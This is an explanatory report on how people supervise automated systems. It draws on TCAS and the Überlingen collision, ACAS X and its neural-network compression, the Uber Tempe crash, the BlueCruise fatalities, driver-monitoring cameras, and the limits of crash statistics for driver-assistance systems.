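Drivers get far less training than pilots. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes internal research Ford did before it launched BlueCruise, its hands-free system for motorways, in 2021. Such systems generally use trained networks to recognise lane markings, while engineers write the rules for switching between modes. Most of the misunderstandings Ford found were about those rules.

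In June 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a rival system from General Motors. One in four wrongly believed that if the automatic steering failed and the car left its lane, the system would bring it back. The first warning to take over was a flashing green light, and 80% missed it, though they noticed later warnings. General Motors says the study doesn't reflect its current system.

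In 2019, Ford tested its own system, which was still in development, on a California highway. More than half the drivers failed to press the correct button for adaptive cruise control, and 60% wrongly believed that the car would return to its lane by itself. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take over, 10% did not respond to the first warnings. The 60% can't be compared directly with the one in four for Super Cruise, because the cars, roads and drivers were different.

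Ford says it then improved the dashboard graphics and warnings, and that nearly all participants in its pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive. This doesn't show what they would remember months later, or what someone who borrowed the car would know.

Ford also says it has found no sign of confusion since the launch. NHTSA, which opened an investigation after two fatal crashes in 2024, has received more than 2,000 reports of problems with BlueCruise or Ford's other automated driving features. By Ford's count, about three dozen of the reports involved crashes, nine of them with BlueCruise. If De Boer and Dekker are right about pilots, some drivers may also report a malfunction when they have misunderstood the mode, though a report of a problem doesn't prove confusion.

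In a disputed crash near Toledo, Ohio, a man driving a Ford F-150 pickup reportedly tapped the brakes as he took a motorway exit, and the truck accelerated. It hit a guardrail and landed upside down. In a court filing contesting his traffic ticket, he claimed the truck "went out of control, due to cruise-control malfunction". His wife, a Ford engineer who was in the passenger seat, told the company that he had tried to turn BlueCruise off because the truck was drifting, but that it would not turn off. He later paid a fine for a reduced charge.

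Ford disputes this account. It says the truck's data show that neither BlueCruise nor cruise control was active in the 20 seconds before the crash, and that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. If so, he may have pressed the wrong pedal and blamed a system that was already off. But both sides had an interest in their own version, because the driver had a ticket to contest and Ford has a product under investigation. An independent reading of the truck's data, including whether he touched the brake, would be much stronger evidence than either account.

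## When a collision-avoidance system contradicts an air traffic controller

Even a pilot who knows which mode every machine on board is in can receive opposite instructions from a collision-avoidance system and an air traffic controller. Most airliners carry such a system, called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). It is conventional automation and normally only advises. It gives instructions through a synthetic voice and a display, and the pilot carries them out.

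### How TCAS chooses an instruction

TCAS sends out radio queries, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply and uses a directional antenna to estimate its bearing. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

Once a second, TCAS estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

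time = range / closing speed.

Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots are 5/600 of an hour, or 30 seconds, from their closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS gives a warning ("traffic, traffic") 48 seconds before that point and an instruction at 35 seconds. At lower altitudes these times are shorter, falling to as little as 20 and 15 seconds, according to FAA slides. The warning prepares the crew, who should not manoeuvre because of it alone.

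The formula works badly when aircraft close slowly. Two aircraft half a nautical mile apart and closing at 30 knots have 60 seconds left by the formula, but a small turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also reacts to distance alone. The threshold for an instruction is between 0.2 and 1.1 nautical miles. TCAS gives no instruction if the aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally.

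TCAS chooses between climbing and descending by calculating what each would achieve. The target is a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet with as little deviation as possible, and if both directions would work, TCAS gives priority to the one that doesn't cross the other aircraft's altitude (FAA slides). The systems on the two aircraft exchange their choices by radio, so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both systems choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches.

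The system is designed for a pilot who reacts within five seconds and changes vertical speed at a quarter of a g until it reaches 1,500 feet per minute. In 35 seconds, that moves the aircraft about 700 feet. If both crews obey, the gap between the aircraft grows by about 1,400 feet. If one crew ignores the instruction and stays level, the gap still grows by about 700 feet. The method fails when one crew obeys and the other moves in the same direction.

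### Überlingen

A collision-avoidance system contradicted an air traffic controller on the night of 1 July 2002 near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

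An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a night-time practice that management had tolerated for years. Work on the radar system had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation, and his main telephone lines were out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him eleven times.

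| Seconds before the collision | Tu-154M | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warning | TCAS warning |
| 43 | Air traffic controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | Crew starts down; TCAS instruction to climb | TCAS instruction to descend, which the crew obeys |
| 29 | Air traffic controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS instruction to descend faster |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
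| 8 | TCAS instruction to climb faster | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the air traffic controller. The crew kept descending. The controller then told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

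The air traffic controller didn't know about either TCAS instruction. No data link sent them to the ground, so he depended on the crews to report them. The 757's report was delayed because the captain was flying alone while his copilot returned from the toilet, and then because the radio frequency was busy. When the two pilots reported their descent, they spoke over each other, and the Airbus was calling on another frequency. The controller had already turned to the Airbus, believing he had solved the problem. His radar picture also refreshed only every 12 seconds, so it was slow to show that the 757 was descending.

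All 71 people died. The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the same instruction, either the controller's or TCAS's. The Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below the 757 if the 757 had stayed level, and the aircraft would have moved apart if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

### What pilots had been told

The documents that should have settled the priority pointed both ways.

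| Document | For following TCAS | For relying on something else |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency | Avoid manoeuvres opposite to an instruction | Pilots keep their "best judgement and full authority" |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | Follow the instruction even against an air traffic clearance | TCAS is a "backup" to air traffic control |
| Tu-154M manual | Never manoeuvre against an instruction | Air traffic control is the main protection against collisions |
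| 757 operator's manual | Never manoeuvre against an instruction | Disregard it if the crew has identified the traffic and clearly needs no deviation |

ICAO's warning against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS instruction appeared in a mainly technical annex, where pilots were unlikely to look for it. A training leaflet from Europe's joint aviation authorities stated directly that TCAS took priority over the controller, but neither aircraft came from a member state.

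Training had not prepared either crew for this conflict. The Tupolev pilots had studied TCAS in class and in a parked aircraft, but their airline had no simulator equipped with it. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, and neither pilot had received a real instruction from it. The 757 crew had practised in a simulator, but their exercises never included a controller who contradicted TCAS. The BFU identified the contradictory rules as a systemic cause of the collision, along with the staffing in Zurich.

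The authorities had already had a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft, a 747 and a DC-10, nearly collided over Shizuoka with 677 people on board. The air traffic controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but told the 747 instead. TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. A sudden manoeuvre by the 747's pilots avoided the collision, by a few metres according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, but injured about 100 people on board. If the controller had named the right flight, his instruction would have agreed with TCAS. Seventeen months later, the international rules were still unclear on whether TCAS or the controller had priority.

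### A clear rule and a better reversal

In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS instructions whatever an air traffic controller says before, during or afterwards. ICAO adopted that priority. Pilots must follow the instruction unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the air traffic controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. This restriction on controllers already existed in 2002, but it works only if the controller receives the crew's first report, so BFU also recommended sending TCAS instructions to the ground automatically.

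The software needed a correction too. Both aircraft used version 7.0, which could reverse an instruction, for example from "descend" to "climb". To prevent repeated reversals, it did so only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, at least nine seconds had passed since the first instruction and at least four seconds remained. The Tupolev and the 757 descended almost side by side, so they never met the conditions for a reversal.

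A change to improve how TCAS II reverses its instructions was proposed in 2004, after European cases in which one aircraft did not follow its instruction (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). The resulting version 7.1 improves reversals in these "vertical chases", and European rules now require it, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*.

A rough calculation suggests that a reversal at Überlingen could have left the two aircraft about 1,000 feet apart vertically, provided the Tupolev's crew didn't start climbing too. The calculation assumes that 22 seconds before the collision, the 757 received an instruction to climb instead of one to descend faster. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and a pull of 0.35 g, the values TCAS assumes for a stronger instruction, the 757 would have finished about 300 feet higher than it was when the instruction came. The Tupolev, descending at about 2,000 feet per minute,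 would have finished about 700 feet lower.

### ACAS X and its table of costs

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote for different kinds of encounter. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up the action with the lowest expected cost in a table. Developers compute the table in advance with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter. At the last moment the cost is known: a collision might cost 10,000 and a miss nothing. One second earlier, the computer works out where each action could lead, and how likely each result is, and uses the costs it has just calculated. It repeats this for earlier and earlier moments:

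J(s) = min_a [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)].

Here s is the situation, including the aircraft's relative height and vertical speeds, and a is an action. c is the immediate cost of that action, such as the disturbance of an unnecessary climb. P is the probability that the action leads to the new situation s′. J(s) is the lowest expected cost from s onwards.

Suppose any instruction costs 50, and the computer has worked out these chances of a collision for one situation.

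| Action | Cost of instruction | Chance of collision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0 | 3% | 300 |
| Climb | 50 | 0.2% | 70 |
| Descend | 50 | 1% | 150 |

The best action is to climb. If the chance of a collision without an instruction were only 0.4%, doing nothing would have a penalty of 40 and be the best choice. ACAS X can therefore leave out instructions in low-risk encounters. A specialist from MIT Lincoln Laboratory told a US hearing in 2025 that it also copes better with unexpected manoeuvres. If a crew goes the wrong way, the table already has an entry for the new situation.

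By this definition, ACAS X is still conventional automation. Its table involves no neural network, and engineers set the penalties and wrote the model of how aircraft move, though they did not write the individual entries.

### Squeezing the table into neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can give horizontal instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) puts its lookup table at more than 2 gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in about 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous instruction (five possibilities) and a range of times until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

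This makes ACAS Xu a controller trained on the table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reported that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. But a simulation tests only some encounters, and a small error can change which turn is selected. If the table gives a left turn a score of 70 and a right turn 72, and the lower score wins, an error of 3 is enough to make the network select the right turn.

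Many early mathematical checks covered only single outputs, such as whether a network ever calls for a strong turn when the other aircraft is far away. A network can pass such a check and still fail to avoid a collision, for example by alternating between left and right turns until it is too late. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argued that a check must also follow the aircraft's motion. It introduced two open-source test systems because parts of the real one were not public. Researchers proved that networks for these simplified systems avoid collisions.

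In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked the prototype's neural networks together with the aircraft's motion. They found the system unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with its advisories and an intruder that flies straight. Those assumptions should have made collisions easier to avoid, so the result counts heavily against the networks. It doesn't show that the finished ACAS Xu, which uses certified tables, is unsafe.

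*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes one repair, a hybrid that keeps part of the table. It divides all possible situations into boxes and checks whether the network's possible instructions in each box agree with the table. Where they don't, the table can be used instead. In an earlier study, the network took up most of the hybrid's memory, which suggests that most of the table was unnecessary.

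*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use a neural network. It stores the table as a chain of yes/no questions in which identical parts appear only once, and it reproduces every entry exactly. If it fits on the aircraft's computer and runs fast enough, there is little reason to accept a network's errors for the present table, although networks might still help with a much larger one.

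### Where ACAS X stands in 2026

FlightGlobal reports that by early 2026, US and European regulators had acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace. Proposed US legislation still called for an FAA plan to bring the system into widespread use.

The pressure came from the collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter over the Potomac River in Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. The airliner's TCAS gave no instruction because it is designed to withhold instructions at low altitude. The FAA's TCAS manager said that the airliner version of ACAS X, with its present limits, would also have given none. In a simulation, a prototype for helicopters warned the Army crew 73 seconds before the collision.

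Congress has since focused on a simpler technology, ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree on ADS-B In requirement* (2026) reports that US investigators estimated alerts based on it could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. In November 2026, House and Senate negotiators reached a deal to require it, but Congress still had to pass the law and the military provisions were unresolved, according to Walsh's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026). The Senate's bill would require it by the end of 2031.

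### How often pilots obey, and why some don't

Investigators can more easily find out why pilots disobey TCAS than how often they do. European monitoring of version 7.0 found many cases in which pilots responded wrongly to the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust". This always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but these pilots did so faster. Version 7.1 replaced the instruction with "level off, level off". These cases show that the wording was poor, but calculating a rate of disobedience would require the total number of instructions and a definition of obedience. At Überlingen, for example, the 757's captain began his descent within five seconds but took 12 seconds to reach the full rate, compared with about eight under the design assumptions. The BFU judged his response correct, but a strict computer check might count it as too slow.

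How crews disobey matters as much as how often. Suppose each crew obeys the system nine times in ten, independently of the other, and half of those who disobey do the opposite of what it instructs. In 9% of encounters (2 × 0.9 × 0.05), one crew would obey and the other would do the opposite, so both aircraft would climb or both would descend. This would never happen if all the disobedient crews stayed level instead.

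Some crews hesitate to respond because they don't want to depart from an air traffic clearance or fear trouble with the regulator afterwards, according to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The guidance warns that a crew that doesn't respond takes on the responsibility for avoiding the other aircraft. BFU suggested that the Tupolev's commander trusted air traffic control more, had reservations about TCAS, or didn't know that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite instruction. He had also begun to descend before he received the TCAS instruction to climb, so following it meant reversing a decision he had just made.

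Other pilots rely on their eyes. The Tupolev's crew saw the 757 almost a minute before the collision, when it looked about as large as a 1.5-millimetre dot seen from one metre away. Eight seconds before the collision, it was still only about a centimetre across on the same scale. At night and at high altitude, the crew could not tell from its lights whether it was above or below them.

### Should TCAS always have priority?

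The best argument for a fixed rule on whether to follow TCAS or the controller is that each crew needs to know what the other will do. TCAS coordinates the two aircraft and recalculates every second, while a controller may be looking at an old radar picture and can't be sure that both crews will hear an instruction in time. It is easier to decide here than elsewhere whether a person should have final authority, because the pilot has about half a minute to act and rarely has better information than TCAS.

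TCAS can still be wrong. Suppose a faulty transponder reports an altitude 400 feet too high. An aircraft 200 feet below an airliner then seems to be 200 feet above it, and the airliner's crew may receive a TCAS instruction to descend towards it. A fixed rule to follow TCAS would make them obey. But an air traffic controller would usually be no more able to notice the error, because his screen shows the altitude from the same transponder.

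Unnecessary instructions are a weaker objection. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and its crew plans to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. When it is still 1,500 feet below, it is 30 seconds from the other's altitude, and TCAS may intervene because it has no information about the plan. If the instruction is "level off", the crew loses very little by obeying. An unnecessary climb of 700 feet is more serious, since it could use up most of the usual 1,000-foot gap to an aircraft overhead, but it is still much less dangerous than ignoring a real threat. Pilots would also come to distrust a system that often gave unnecessary instructions. That is a good reason to reduce them, but not to let each crew decide during an encounter whether to obey.

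The rule needs exceptions for dangers that TCAS can't assess. Warnings that the aircraft is about to stall or hit terrain take precedence over TCAS instructions. A pilot who can't safely follow a TCAS instruction should, if possible, avoid doing the opposite, because the other crew is probably already using that space to escape.

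## When a driver must catch the machine's mistakes

In a partially automated car, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the car makes a mistake. Engineers call this Level 2 on a scale from 0 (the driver does everything) to 5 (the car never needs a driver). The driver may get no instruction and have only a few seconds to react, while a pilot who receives a TCAS instruction has about half a minute and knows which way to go.

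### Why watching is harder than driving

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they didn't know how to automate. The operator then supervises a machine that does the routine work better than she does. She loses skill without practice, though a breakdown may demand more skill than the routine work did.

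Bainbridge pointed out that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for much more than half an hour if very little happens. A driver who steers by hand and looks away for five seconds will probably drift, which teaches her to watch the road. With automatic steering, nothing happens when she looks away, so she comes to believe it's safe. Cummings, who wrote about the stickers on the stop sign, expects people who take their hands off the wheel to take their minds off driving too, according to WTOP. A 2021 MIT study cited by CNN found that Tesla drivers looked away from the road more often with Autopilot on, though this may be partly because they switched it on where the road was easy.

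When the driver looks up again, she has to work out what is happening on the road, and one glance isn't enough. The main sign that a vehicle ahead has stopped is that it grows in her view. From a car travelling at 30 metres per second, a stationary lorry 110 metres away looks 38% wider after one second but only 6% wider after a glance of 0.2 seconds, so she may see the lorry and still assume that it is moving.

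The car may not warn her either. A controller that has failed to detect an obstacle can't sound an alarm about it.

### How quickly drivers take over

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people use an automated car in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. The median response time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 for drivers who had been reading, and the slowest driver took almost 26. Drivers respond faster in an emergency. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave 32 drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds to take over before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds acted sooner, but their responses were generally worse.

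Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. Drivers were slower when holding a phone, and faster when alerted by a sound or vibration than by a visual signal alone. At 75 mph, a car travels 90 metres in 2.7 seconds and needs another 70 to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². Merat and colleagues (2014) found in a simulator that, after taking the wheel, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

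Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, and the volunteers know something is likely to happen. They may face several emergencies in an hour, whereas a car owner might go months without one. Most of these experiments also used an alarm, so they measured how fast people respond to a warning, not whether they notice a danger on their own.

Victor and colleagues (2018) tested the second ability on a track with real cars. Each of their 76 drivers supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for half an hour, then headed for a stationary car or a large bag without braking. Twenty-one drivers, or 28%, crashed while looking at the obstacle. The researchers had explained the car's limits beforehand, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Those who crashed had apparently seen the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. A test track differs from a motorway,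 but this result is harder to dismiss than a reaction time measured in a simulator.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat, and street lights lit the road. Uber's trained controller used networks to classify objects and rules written by engineers to respond to them.

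The investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Returned to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle on a collision course, and began a one-second delay |
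| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow down gently |

*Blind Spot* explains that the changing labels mattered because the software discarded her earlier positions whenever the label changed. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, for example, she would have moved 4.2 metres towards the car's path in three seconds, which is easy to detect from a continuous record. Software that keeps starting again registers a series of new objects that have hardly moved. Uber had also not programmed the system to allow for pedestrians outside a crossing, according to Smart Cities Dive.

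Uber had built in the delay to prevent braking for false alarms. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would not have stopped it in time, but the car would have hit her at roughly 10 to 15 mph instead of nearly 40. Even after the delay, the car was programmed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely, so it slowed gently when hard braking could still have reduced the impact.

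The Volvo's own emergency brake might have prevented Herzberg's death. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber disabled the brake whenever Uber's system was driving because the two were incompatible. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement for the NTSB. The brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

That left the operator as the main safeguard. Bus & Motorcoach News reports that she was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. The alarm came far too late to help her, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to see Herzberg and either avoid her or hit her at a lower speed.

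The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A second person could have noticed that the first had stopped watching, though the task would have been just as boring. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That may well be true, but developers can easily improve how software handles a crash whose details they already know.

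### Two crashes with BlueCruise

Unlike the operator in Tempe, who was an employee testing a prototype, the drivers in two fatal crashes in 2024 were members of the public using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. Ford's own research had already shown that some drivers misunderstood it. BlueCruise uses cameras and radar to recognize the road, and conventional rules to decide when to brake. Both cars, 2022 Mustang Mach-Es, hit stationary vehicles at night. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid them, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

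In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. He had about four times the legal limit of alcohol in his blood, which may explain why he had stopped. The Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda for the last 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed, but he was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total.

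In Philadelphia on 3 March, a Ford driver who had been drinking hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit. One car's driver had stopped to help the other's, and both drivers died. An image from the Ford's driver-facing camera shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel.

Ford had designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, unless the sensors had previously detected them moving, because Ford feared that signs and bridges would cause phantom braking. The separate emergency brake had no such speed limit, but it required a confidence level of 5, on a scale from 0 to 5, from the combined camera and radar data. In Philadelphia the confidence stayed at 0. The system first recorded a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before the crash, when the vehicle was 15 metres away.

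Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stationary vehicle in such conditions, so the driver was the only dependable protection against hitting a stopped car at night on a fast road. The owner's manual warned about limits in general but did not say that the cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph. A driver who relied on the manual would not have known to watch more carefully for that failure.

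On 31 March 2026 the NTSB found that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. It gave distraction as the probable cause in San Antonio, and alcohol and distraction in Philadelphia. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, and for allowing cruise speeds up to 20 mph above the limit even with speed assistance on. The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, asked Ford to change both in new vehicles and asked the regulator to set standards for driver monitoring and for recording crash data.

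Ford replied that it would seriously consider the recommendations and that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. This is a weak defence, because the NTSB was criticising the design itself, and the cruise control worked as Ford had designed it.

### How a camera judges attention

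In the Mach-E, a camera on the steering column monitors the driver's face. Software estimates her head position and eye direction, then assigns her gaze to a zone such as the windscreen, the central screen or a side window. Only gaze at the windscreen counts as attentive. If her gaze stays in other zones for five continuous seconds, the car gives a visual warning, usually with a chime. If she still doesn't look up, the warnings become stronger and the car eventually brakes.

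The timer returned to zero whenever the camera detected a 0.2-second look at the road. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without a warning. Her eyes would be off the road 96% of the time, and at 75 mph she would travel 160 metres during each look away. The driver in San Antonio got warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but none in the last five seconds, when the system rated him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

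One alternative is to add up short distractions. In a method that the Swedish researchers Kircher and Ahlström published in 2009, the driver starts with a buffer of two seconds. The buffer drains while she looks away and refills when she looks ahead, after a pause of 0.1 seconds. Suppose she looks away for 1.5 seconds, looks ahead for 0.2 and looks away again. The buffer falls to 0.5, rises to 0.6 and runs out 0.6 seconds into the second look away, so she gets a warning after 2.3 seconds. Ford's timer would have restarted at 1.7 seconds. Because the stricter method could annoy a driver checking her mirrors before a lane change, it allows extra time for mirrors.

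Better timing would not have solved the problem in Philadelphia. The camera estimates where the driver's eyes point but not what they are focused on. A phone 60 centimetres from the driver and a car 60 metres away can lie in the same direction. The system placed this driver's gaze on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. It also wasn't designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness.

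Older systems measure the torque that the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel, which is an even weaker measure of attention. NHTSA studied crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles. CNN reports that in 37 of the 43 crashes with detailed data, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before impact.

Trials suggest that reminders change where drivers look more reliably than they improve supervision. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people new to Autopilot used it for a month. They soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated, and escalated warnings fell by nearly two-thirds after the first week. But they spent more time doing other things between warnings. The sample was small. The system also relied on steering torque, so a good camera system might do better. The test track experiment is more worrying for camera systems, because more than a quarter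 of the drivers crashed even though the reminders worked.

### The US investigations of Tesla and Comma.ai

NHTSA examined 956 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot from January 2018 to August 2023, in which 29 people died. It concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger reminders, and NHTSA later opened a separate inquiry into whether the recall was enough.

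NHTSA's main investigation of Full Self-Driving, a trained controller, concerns fog, glare and dust. These can blind the cameras, the system's only means of seeing the road. Tesla had added software to detect this and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the poor conditions, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

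On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before any recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA planned to examine six more incidents, according to EcoloAuto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla*. NHTSA has not found the system defective.

A second investigation, from October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. It covered 2.9 million cars and 62 complaints by December, according to Ott in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Tesla maintains that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene, which can be true even if the car gave no warning before behaving erratically, as NHTSA says many drivers in crashes reported. NHTSA is also investigating the crash in Katy, where the driver had overridden the system, according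 to Campbell (2026) in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*.

Comma.ai sells a device that owners add to an existing car. Its software, openpilot, uses a trained network to help steer and control speed. On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of five crashes in which cars with the device hit slow or stopped vehicles, killing three people and injuring eleven. Castillo (2026), in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, notes that the systems were powered on or engaged in several of the crashes, but does not say that they were driving in all five.

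In February, a Toyota in Louisiana hit an empty police car that had its emergency lights on, killing two people in the back of the Toyota. The Toyota was using FrogPilot, a third-party version of Comma.ai's openpilot, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026). Comma.ai warns on its website that stationary vehicles can impair its cruise control, and its device has a camera that monitors the driver.

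Because anyone can modify openpilot, NHTSA has to establish which hardware and software each car was using. In some cars, the manufacturer's radar may also have been controlling the distance to the vehicle ahead. A failure to brake could have come from Comma.ai's software, someone's modification or the car's original equipment, and the driver would have had little chance of knowing which.

According to NHTSA, none of its ten newest investigations, opened between 23 October and 19 November 2026, was another case about either company's driving system.

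### Are drivers safer with the system?

Makers argue that an attentive driver with the system is safer than a driver alone. For the third quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 1.29 million miles without it. The gap is partly due to where drivers use Autopilot, which is mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer with or without it.

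Differences in where people drive can make an assistance system look safer than it is. Suppose every car has 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads, with or without the system. If drivers do 90% of their assisted miles on motorways, the assisted rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65. If they do only 30% of their unassisted miles there, the unassisted rate is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.55. The assisted rate is 58% lower even though the system prevents no crashes. When the researcher Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type, most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

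The word "attentive" causes another problem, because the system may change how often drivers are attentive. Let a be the share of the time a driver pays attention. Her overall risk is

R = a × R_attentive + (1 − a) × R_inattentive.

Suppose that without the system she is attentive 95% of the time, with a crash risk of 1 when attentive and 10 when not. Her overall risk is 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45. The system cuts these risks to 0.5 and 6, but her attention falls to 80%. Her overall risk is now 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6. The system makes her safer both when she is attentive and when she isn't, yet she is more likely to crash overall. So even if the makers' claim is true, the system may not prevent crashes.

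Insurance data avoid some of these problems because researchers can compare cars with and without the system, regardless of who drives them or how they use it. The IIHS and its partner institute studied Nissan and BMW models in 2024 and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. These were early systems, and newer ones may perform better, but the evidence that emergency braking prevents crashes is much stronger.

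The official crash reports can't settle the question either. NHTSA requires carmakers to report a serious crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it, but they can only report crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* uses the case to argue for stricter reporting, since Ford was already collecting data from its cars for its own purposes. NHTSA believes limits in Tesla's data may also have led to under-reporting.

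Even with a complete count of crashes, no one could calculate a crash rate without knowing how many miles were driven with the system on each type of road. Espeland (2026) presented NHTSA's statistics on driverless cars, which come from the same reporting scheme, and stated that these statistics do not support any safety claims.

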